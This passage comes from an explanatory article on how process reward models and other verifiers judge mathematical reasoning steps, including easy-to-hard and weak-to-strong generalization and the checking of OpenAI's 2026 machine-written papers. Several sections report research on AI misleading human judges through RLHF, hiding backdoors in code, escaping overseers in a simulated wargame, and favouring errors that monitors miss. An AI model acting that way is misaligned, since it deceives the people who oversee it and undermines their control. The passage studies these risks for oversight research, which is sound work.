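The improvement on interview problems is substantial, and random selection can't explain it, because randomly chosen programs from the 34B generator solved only about 16 of them. There are too few competition problems to support a conclusion. The test extends the easy-to-hard result to a second subject, but it adds no evidence about judging steps because the evaluator was an ORM.

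### New questions that are not harder questions

The test on new exam questions by Lightman and colleagues, two parts of which came up earlier, also covered physics and chemistry. These were new subjects for the evaluators, which had trained on MATH. The full results, again with 100 solutions per question, were:

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
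| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM did best on every exam, while the ORM did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams. This is good evidence that a PRM's judgement can carry over to new questions and neighbouring subjects.

The test on AP and AMC questions in "Let's Verify Step by Step" is weak evidence that a PRM trained on easy problems can judge hard ones. The PRM had already trained on hard problems, because its training set, PRM800K, covers all five difficulty levels of MATH. Most of the AP questions were also easy enough for a majority vote to get right. The AMC questions were the hardest for the generator, and on these the PRM's lead over the ORM was smallest, at about 4 percentage points, or three to four questions. "Let's Verify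 Step by Step" claims only that the PRM tolerates "a modest amount of distribution shift".

### Do generators transfer from easy problems to hard ones?

The studies most often cited against easy-to-hard generalization concern generators. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) started this debate. It found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. The questions were largely multiple-choice, such as those in the school science dataset ARC. A generator can do well on such a test by picking a correct answer, without writing a long solution.

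Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They measured difficulty by how often language models get a question right, instead of by how hard people think it is. Using published results for thousands of models, they fitted a standard formula from educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If the difficulty is 2 units higher than the ability, the chance is about 12%.

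One study sorted each of six datasets into ten difficulty groups, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine. Transfer was strongest between neighbouring groups and weakened as the difficulty gap grew. At large gaps, fine-tuning sometimes made the model worse. The pattern was similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Kordi et al. say their results challenge the claims of both Hase et al. and Sun et al. Their disagreement with Hase et al. is real but limited, since they acknowledge that Hase et al. also noticed that the benefit of easy data may shrink when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions is large. The two studies also defined difficulty differently. Kordi et al. found that human measures of difficulty often correlate weakly with what models find hard. In the MATH data, for example, the number of reasoning steps had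 a correlation of −0.08 with their measure. A "hard" group chosen by people can therefore contain many questions that are easy for a model, which would make transfer look better than it is.

This criticism is weaker against Sun and colleagues' main result. MATH's levels do track difficulty for Llemma, since the generator trained on easy PRM800K solutions solved 28% of the easy problems and 12% of the hard ones. More importantly, Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned generators and did not test evaluators. Sun and colleagues expected generators to transfer weakly, which is why they turned to evaluators.

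The training sets were also very small, with about 132 problems in each group of the MATH data and 1,324 in total. Fine-tuning a capable model on so few problems may change it little or make it worse for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Still, the finding that transfer depends on the size of the difficulty gap is a good reason to test evaluators the same way, with many difficulty levels instead of two.

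In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit for generators trained by reinforcement learning. They trained a separate model on each of five difficulty levels of MATH problems. Models trained on harder levels did well on easier ones, but models trained on easier levels did poorly on harder ones. The five models' average scores across all levels were nearly identical, so the averages did not show these differences.

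In Sun and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, generators trained with PPO on human-labelled data solved 24 hard test problems after training on hard problems alone, and 37 after training on easy ones. The results probably differ because the benefit of training on hard problems depends on how hard they are for the starting model. The Qwen models that Chen and colleagues used solved between 62% and 69% of MATH problems before training, so hard problems gave them a useful mix of successes and failures. Llemma 7B solved so few hard problems that it had little success to learn from.

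### Finding errors in harder solutions

Re-ranking measures an evaluator only indirectly. *ProcessBench* (2024), the error-finding benchmark described earlier, tests its judgement of steps directly, on 3,400 solutions.

The scores given earlier for a PRM trained on PRM800K can be read as an easy-to-hard test, because PRM800K contains only MATH problems. The PRM's score fell from 62.6 on MATH to 44.3 on Omni-MATH, so it kept a good part of its ability on harder problems, but the loss was large. A lack of hard training examples doesn't explain all of the loss. GPT-5.4, which was only prompted, also did worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, so some errors in harder solutions are more difficult to see.

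PRMs trained on automatic labels did worse when the benchmark appeared. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the PRMs of the time generally failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. These PRMs often did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. Evaluators that write out their checks, such as the small model trained with TIPS, have since done much better on the hardest problems.

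More step labels also seem to help. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reports that a new training method beat a Qwen PRM by 4.2% on the MATH part of the benchmark. But the Qwen PRM, which had learned from many more step labels, was still the best overall. A lead on MATH therefore doesn't guarantee a lead on harder problems.

*ProcessBench* also shows that a correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. The table gives the share of solutions with correct answers in which people found a wrong step.

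| Problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
| --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

The share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning rose with difficulty for all the generators in the benchmark. Stronger generators might make fewer such errors, but at these rates, about half the solutions labelled "correct" in an ORM's Omni-MATH training data would be flawed. This favours training on easy problems, where final-answer labels are more accurate, provided the evaluator can then judge harder ones.

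It also weakens the re-ranking evidence, because Sun and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues checked only the final answers of the chosen solutions. On hard problems, some of the successes they counted were probably solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the evaluator should have rejected.

### Expert labels on olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* is a harder test, where many solutions are proofs with no short answer to check. Researchers at Salesforce took 80 problems from recent olympiads and collected solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematically trained annotators, most with advanced degrees, had the official solutions for reference. They labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and accepted 58% of them.

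The annotators applied a strict standard, rejecting any step that depended on an earlier mistake and any true step that the generator hadn't justified properly. For one olympiad problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that two expressions were always equal but proved it for only one value. The annotators rejected the step, but an open model with 36 billion parameters accepted it without mentioning the gap.

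The researchers tested 29 evaluators. As in *ProcessBench*, the score is a harmonic mean, here of the percentage of correct steps accepted and the percentage of wrong steps caught. An evaluator that accepts every step therefore scores 0, and one that accepts 95% of correct steps but catches only 10% of wrong ones scores about 18. The table shows some of the results from October 2025.

| Evaluator | Judging each step | Judging whole solutions | Finding the first error |
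| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |

The bottom two rows are PRMs that output only scores. The larger one is the same PRM that scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench*. Its score is much lower here because the problems were harder, the generators were stronger, most solutions had no short answer, and the annotators required justification as well as truth. Training on solutions with checkable answers would not have taught a PRM to require justification.

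The researchers also describe the PRMs as far worse than random guessing at finding the first error, but they assign a random guesser a score of 50. That seems unfair, because the solutions average about nine steps and a guesser would usually pick the wrong one. Although the PRMs did poorly, they had learned something.

Weak evaluators failed mainly by accepting nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on the older benchmark but only 2.5 on this one. The researchers noticed that models that were better at solving hard problems also tended to catch more errors, and suggest that checking such problems may require some ability to solve them. If so, labels on easy problems can't make up for a base model that is too weak.

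gpt-oss-20B's score rose from 59.7 to 70.9 when it reasoned for longer before judging the steps. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 of its quicker judgements brought no meaningful gain, although averaging several checks did help in the earlier search experiment with ThinkPRM. On these proofs, an evaluator that judges quickly seems to miss the same gaps every time.

Models judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. The researchers find this encouraging and take it as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But the result shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. A model that accepted every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps it had written correctly, so its two rates would be equal.

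An evaluator's measured performance also depends on which model wrote the solutions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator of the three, than in solutions by the other two. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions. Sun and colleagues' evaluators judged solutions by Llemma, a weak generator by current standards whose mistakes on hard problems were often blunders such as mixing up units. A stronger generator would make fewer of these blunders, and the remaining errors would be the ones that look most like good reasoning.

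## What happens when the model is stronger than those who judge it?

In most experiments so far, the evaluator came from a model about as capable as the generator, and the researchers knew the right answers. Neither condition holds when the generator outperforms its judges. It writes longer arguments, uses ideas its judges haven't met and makes errors that are harder to see, and nobody has an answer key for catching the judges' own mistakes.

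Experiments show that a weak judge can still teach a stronger model something. The results are poorest for reward models, which are the models most similar to PRMs in those experiments. Mathematicians have faced the same difficulty in practice since October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts on open problems.

### Long arguments

Suppose an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent of one another. It passes a correct solution of n steps without a flag with probability 0.99^n:

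| Steps in a correct solution | Chance of no flag |
| --- | --- |
| 9 (about the average in *Hard2Verify*) | 91% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

To pass 95% of correct 200-step proofs, the evaluator could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 3,900.

Greater length mainly makes flags less informative. Suppose half of the proofs are correct, the other half contain exactly one error each, and the evaluator catches that error 80% of the time. A proof with no flags is then correct 83% of the time, whether it has nine steps or 200. But among flagged proofs, about 10% of the nine-step ones are correct, compared with 47% of the 200-step ones. Since half of all the proofs are correct, a flag on a 200-step proof is almost no evidence of an error.

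A person can make this arrangement work by checking the flagged steps, but only as long as they can tell a false flag from a real one. A correct 200-step proof gets two false flags on average, and checking two steps is much quicker than reading 200.

Repeated checks help if the false flags are random. If three checks vote on each step, the chance of passing a correct 200-step proof rises from 13% to 94%. But an evaluator that rejects a step because the technique is unfamiliar will probably reject it all three times, leaving the chance near 13%. In *Hard2Verify*, voting over repeated quick judgements of olympiad proofs barely improved the results, which suggests the second case.

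Scoring steps instead of flagging them leaves the same problem. The product of 200 scores of 0.99 is also 0.13. If the proof's score is instead the minimum of its step scores, each extra step is another chance for a correct proof to get an undeserved low score.

Human mathematicians also have trouble with long proofs. In 2013, Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, the repaired proof ran to more than 500 pages and was not formally verified until November 2026. The column also reports that Axiom Math, a startup, found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while translating the classification of finite simple groups into checkable code. An evaluator would have been right to flag each of those 96 steps, but a rule that rejects any proof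 with a bad step would have rejected a sound theorem.

### Unfamiliar steps and no answer key

Random labelling errors can do less harm than systematic ones. If labellers misjudge a random 20% of steps, most labels on any kind of step are still right, and an evaluator trained on enough of them can learn the correct rule. If the labellers instead reject every step that uses a technique they don't know, and such steps make up 20% of the data, the evaluator learns to reject that technique, and more labels from the same people would reinforce the mistake.

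An answer key helps to expose such mistakes. The PRM800K labellers could see the final answer, so they knew when to keep looking for an error. Most research mathematics has no short answer that labellers could be shown. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on ten research-level problems and notes that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". The experts who set those problems had already solved at least some of them, whereas a reviewer judging a proof of an open problem has no known solution to compare it with.

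Developers also lose the known answers that earlier experiments used to detect reward hacking and choose which version of a generator to keep.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, looked for a way to examine this situation before it arrived. They replaced the human supervisor with a small model and the superhuman system with a larger one:

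1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

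where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that merely copies its supervisor gets 0.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

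| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% across small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
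| Comparing ChatGPT replies | Roughly 10%, almost never over 20% | Further training without labels |

The last row concerns a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. It is the most similar of the three to a PRM, though it judges whole replies rather than individual steps. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human approval will probably work poorly for superhuman models without better methods.

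Step-level judging might do better than that row suggests. Like the classification tasks, checking a line of algebra has a definite answer, while people's preferences between replies are partly a matter of taste. But the study has no experiment on steps, so it gives little basis for predicting where a PRM would fall between the best and worst results.

The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions even where the weak labels contradict them. It worked best when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method makes sense if pretraining has already given the student better knowledge than the labels reflect, and the labels only need to bring it out. If the student's predictions about a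 new kind of step are confident but wrong, the same term would presumably strengthen the error.

Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if they copied errors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, accuracy rose early in training and then fell, in some cases before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the performance gap for reward models and 15 for the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

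Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder than the version they studied. Their large models were pretrained on a great deal of human-level work, so training only had to elicit human-level performance, whereas superhuman knowledge may be harder to elicit. Future models will also be very good at predicting human behaviour, which could make it easier for them to learn what a person would say instead of what is true. A PRM, for example, would learn to predict which steps a labeller would approve.

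*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) later found that a student model improves on its supervisor largely when their knowledge differs. A supervisor adds less when its knowledge overlaps heavily with the student's.

### Noisy labels on hard problems, good labels on easy ones

Weak-to-strong generalization differs from easy-to-hard generalization, which Sun and colleagues tested with their evaluators. In the weak-to-strong setting, the supervisor labels every example, including those it gets wrong, whereas easy-to-hard labels are all reliable but cover only the easy problems.

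A weak-to-strong student may learn its supervisor's mistakes. Training an evaluator only on easy problems keeps those mistakes out of its training data, but also leaves out the kind of step it will later have to judge.

Suppose people label the steps of 1,000 solutions but can reliably judge only 600 of the solutions. Training the PRM on only those 600 relies on easy-to-hard generalization. Keeping all 1,000 relies on weak-to-strong generalization for the other 400, and risks teaching the PRM to penalise good steps that the labellers didn't follow. Using only the 600 seems safer, but it requires knowing which labels to trust, and people don't always know when they have misunderstood something.

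### Measuring oversight across a gap

When the gap between judge and model is large, a natural response is to cross it in stages. People could supervise a slightly stronger model, that model could supervise the next one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this by passing labels through intermediate models. It helped with chess, but it made little difference on the language tasks and no difference with reward models.

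Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would hold. They set up four games that pit overseers against models trying to get past them, then rated each model separately in each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which an overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

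They took their measure of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots. A 400-point gap there means that voters would prefer the stronger model about 10 times out of 11. They fitted curves relating general ability to skill in each game, then used them to calculate the best success rate that a chain of overseers could achieve across a 400-point gap.

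| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The Debate figure looks much better than the others until one remembers that a judge who tosses a coin succeeds half the time.

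Like a long proof, a chain works only if every stage succeeds. If five stages each have an independent 90% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time. Adding stages helps when the smaller ability gap at each stage is much easier to oversee. When the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, a single stage has the highest calculated chance of success.

These are extrapolations, because Engels and colleagues simulated only one level of oversight in each game, never a chain. The opponents were also following instructions to deceive, and some of their backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Still, the backdoor game gives some evidence against the expectation that stronger models make subtler errors. Stronger models did better only because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to notice than those from weaker models.

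A mathematics generator is not usually instructed to hide its errors, but training it against a PRM can still favour the errors that the PRM misses.

### Shared blind spots and persuasive errors

When people can't judge a step, developers can have several models check it, but this helps little if the models miss the same errors. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

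Goel and colleagues found that model judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable, so the strongest available judges may be the most likely to share the generator's mistakes.

Training a model on people's approval can also make their judgement less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people with limited time to judge answers to reading questions and solutions to programming problems. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks, and the judges accepted more wrong answers than before. A PRM trained on labels from such judges would also learn to approve persuasive errors.

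None of these four studies tested step-by-step judging. Burns and colleagues used classifications, chess moves and whole replies; Engels and colleagues scored whole games; and the other two compared or judged complete answers. A single step gives a model less room to persuade than a whole answer, so people might be harder to mislead when they judge step by step, but these experiments can't show whether that's true. *Hard2Verify* does test steps, and it found that the weakest generator's errors were the easiest to catch.

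### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant. The manuscripts contain the kind of reasoning that a PRM for research mathematics would have to judge, although the release was not an experiment on PRMs.

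Many of the results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every inference. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and the model had produced a Lean proof for each. Lean proofs covered far less of the October batch, and accounts differ on how much. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, or about 156 of the 372 groups. Quanta Magazine reports about a third. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the watchdog site Retraction Watch, reports a company representative's estimate that about half the results appeared without full verification. These figures may count different things, but by any of them a large part of the batch had no complete mechanical check.

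The first refutation came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, which invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports changes to their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems. Infobae's later *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from the end of November, says outside experts found them and still lists only three withdrawals.

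Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) have been withdrawn, but this counts only the papers in which someone found a fatal error, and most have had few close readers. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the papers without Lean proofs.

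Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the unverified papers. Suppose the model had found sound proofs for 340 of the 4,000 problems, and a filter passed all of those along with 1% of the unsound attempts at the rest. About 37 of the 377 published proofs would then be unsound, or nearly 10%. These numbers are invented, but nobody outside the company can replace them with real ones without knowing more about the failures and how the papers were selected.

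Errors can also spread between papers, as the sign error did. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a famous open question. According to Leech and colleagues, its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If either result is wrong, a PRM given only this proof could accept every step and still approve a false conclusion.

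The best-supported of the major claims concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model's 199-page paper proves that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which is a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis. The result has a Lean proof that someone outside the company has re-checked in a separate repository. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so a mathematician can read it and see what the code proves. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after publication that, for the release as a whole, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

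### Which threshold has mathematics reached?

The new results pass the first threshold by definition, because nobody had written a solution for the model to imitate. Those that are correct and answer open problems also pass the second, because no person had solved those problems.

Whether they are past the third, where people can't reliably check the work, depends on the paper and on how much time readers have. Someone found the sign error in a day. Leech and colleagues count 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples, and a reader can sometimes verify a counterexample without knowing how anyone found it. Specialists couldn't follow some of the other papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Even the list of summaries ran to about 40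 pages, which one mathematician called overwhelming. So people couldn't check the whole batch in the weeks after its release, although they could probably have checked many of the individual papers.

The mathematician in Information Age also consulted a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A weaker judge might give this verdict on a false proof or on a correct one it couldn't follow, so the verdict alone doesn't show whether the proof is wrong.

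OpenAI's next announcement, on 26 October, went further past the third threshold. It included a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow certain computations must be. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 are in the group examining the proof. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya* reports that the group published an open letter asking other scientists how to verify the claim.

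The announcement also included a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, has a firm mathematical foundation, which is the first half of a Millennium Prize problem. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem, but its members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

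A Lean proof may not show that those written steps are correct either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on a study of OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem could be true even if the paper contains a faulty step, and developers couldn't use the successful Lean check to label the paper's steps as correct for training a PRM.

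## How can steps be checked when no person can check them alone?

The physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof trusted Lean to check inferences that they did not claim to understand. Most reasoning isn't written in a language that a program can check, so researchers have also tried three other methods: a second model that checks the first model's verdicts, written critiques that point people towards possible errors, and training that makes a generator's arguments easier to follow. Each method gives a person or a program an easier question than "is this whole argument right?" but misses errors that the easier question doesn't cover.

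### A second model that checks the verifier

DeepSeek gave up on PRMs while developing R1. In November 2025 it returned to judging written reasoning, this time for olympiad proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a grade. Unlike a PRM it doesn't score every step, but its list should show where the errors are. They built it in four stages:

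1. Mathematicians graded a sample of machine-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.
2. Reinforcement learning trained the verifier to give the same grades. Its reward was 1 − |its grade − the expert's grade|.
3. Mathematicians graded the verifier's reports. From those grades a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to judge whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verdict.
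4. The verifier trained further, with its original reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.

Stage 2 alone can reward a verifier for a wrong objection. A verifier could reject the faulty fraction solution by objecting to line 2, which is correct, and its grade of 0 would still match the expert's and earn the full reward. Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality score of reports on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier both supplied the reward for better reports and scored the results, so some of the rise may come from reports that score higher without being sounder.

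Shao and colleagues then trained a generator against the verifier's grades. They also rewarded it for assessing its own proofs accurately, because it tended to declare them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The reward is

R = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

A generator that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns 0.

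As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and people took longer to label its proofs, so the researchers automated the labeling. The verifier writes many reports on each new proof, and the meta-verifier votes several times on every report that claims a fault. If enough reports with the lowest grade survive the vote, the proof gets that grade. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a grade of 1. The program discards the remaining proofs or sends them to an expert.

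A made-up example shows why this needs both models. Suppose each reading has a 10% chance of catching a subtle flaw. At least one of 64 independent readings will then catch it 99.9% of the time. But if each reading of a correct proof has a 5% chance of producing a false report of a fault, 96% of correct proofs will get at least one false report in 64 readings. If the meta-verifier rejects 95% of the false reports, only about 15% of correct proofs will still have one.

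In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't report the rate of agreement. The procedure is weakest when a proof has a flaw that no reading catches. It then labels the proof 1, and the verifier learns to accept similar proofs.

### Competition results and outside tests

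For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 reports on each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed in all 64 of its reports. According to grading by DeepSeek's own experts, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

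Other groups have tested the finished model, but not the training of its verifier. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) call that training difficult to reproduce, because DeepSeek did not release the training data or reward functions and needed human judgements at several stages. They ran DeepSeek's model on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style proof problems, and it averaged 57.9% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.

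They also applied DeepSeek's cycle of writing, verifying and revising to their own model, which has only 4 billion parameters. Its score on the same benchmark rose from 40.0% to 54.0%, using 17 times as many tokens. A different method, which summarises several parallel attempts and builds on them, reached 56.9% using 22 times as many. The extra computation clearly helped, but explicit verification was not obviously the best way to use it.

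Automatic grades for DeepSeek's proofs depend heavily on how the grader combines its scores. DeepSeek's experts gave its model 61.9% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that averaging an automatic grader's scores gave the model 73.8%, while another scoring rule gave it 57.7%.

The best outside evidence comes from a successor system at Nvidia. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system used three versions of a 550-billion-parameter model to write, verify and revise proofs. Two of the versions each read every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 readings gave it full marks. Official graders gave the system 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its reinforcement learning left out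 DeepSeek's reward for self-assessment, so a system can reach this level without that reward.

Verifiers do worse on university mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 888 machine-written proofs at levels up to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts marked each proof from start to finish instead of stopping at the first error, which is often harmless. The last column below counts a rejection only if the model's explanation agreed well enough with the experts' analysis.

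| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete reason. DeepSeek built its meta-verifier to catch this kind of error. It matters especially for training PRMs, because a label on the wrong step trains the PRM to misjudge that step, even when the verdict on the whole proof is right.

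### Critiques that help people label

A model's list of faults can also go to a person, who decides which are real. OpenAI tested this early on by training models to criticise summaries of short texts, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, 2022). People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that other people had written to mislead. But the models seemed to detect some flaws that they did not describe, so their critiques could not help a labeller find those.

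*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review, which gave the researchers known errors to train on. On naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer to try to fix working code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

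DeepSeek used the same kind of help before it automated its labelling. Its verifier wrote several reports on each proof, so the mathematicians had possible faults to consider as they graded. Shao and colleagues say that this made labelling more efficient, but they don't report how much time it saved or whether the labels became more accurate.

The results from Kong and colleagues suggest how often such a list of objections could mislead a labeller. GPT-5.5 rejected about 21% of valid proofs and gave a wrong or incomplete reason for rejecting 18% of invalid ones. A mathematician who can settle each objection loses only time, but one who can't may defer to the model, in which case the "human" label is really the model's.

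### Critiques of critiques

If a person can't judge a critique of a difficult argument, another model or person could criticise the critique, and so on until the remaining disagreement is simple enough to settle. In the earlier problem about two bags of coloured balls, a critic of the faulty solution would object that Bob can return either of two balls of the same colour. A second critic might reply that those two balls count as one outcome because they look the same.

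A judge who didn't think to recount can still see that Bob's bag holds two such balls and that he is equally likely to pick either. The question has changed from what a probability is to whether two objects are the same object.

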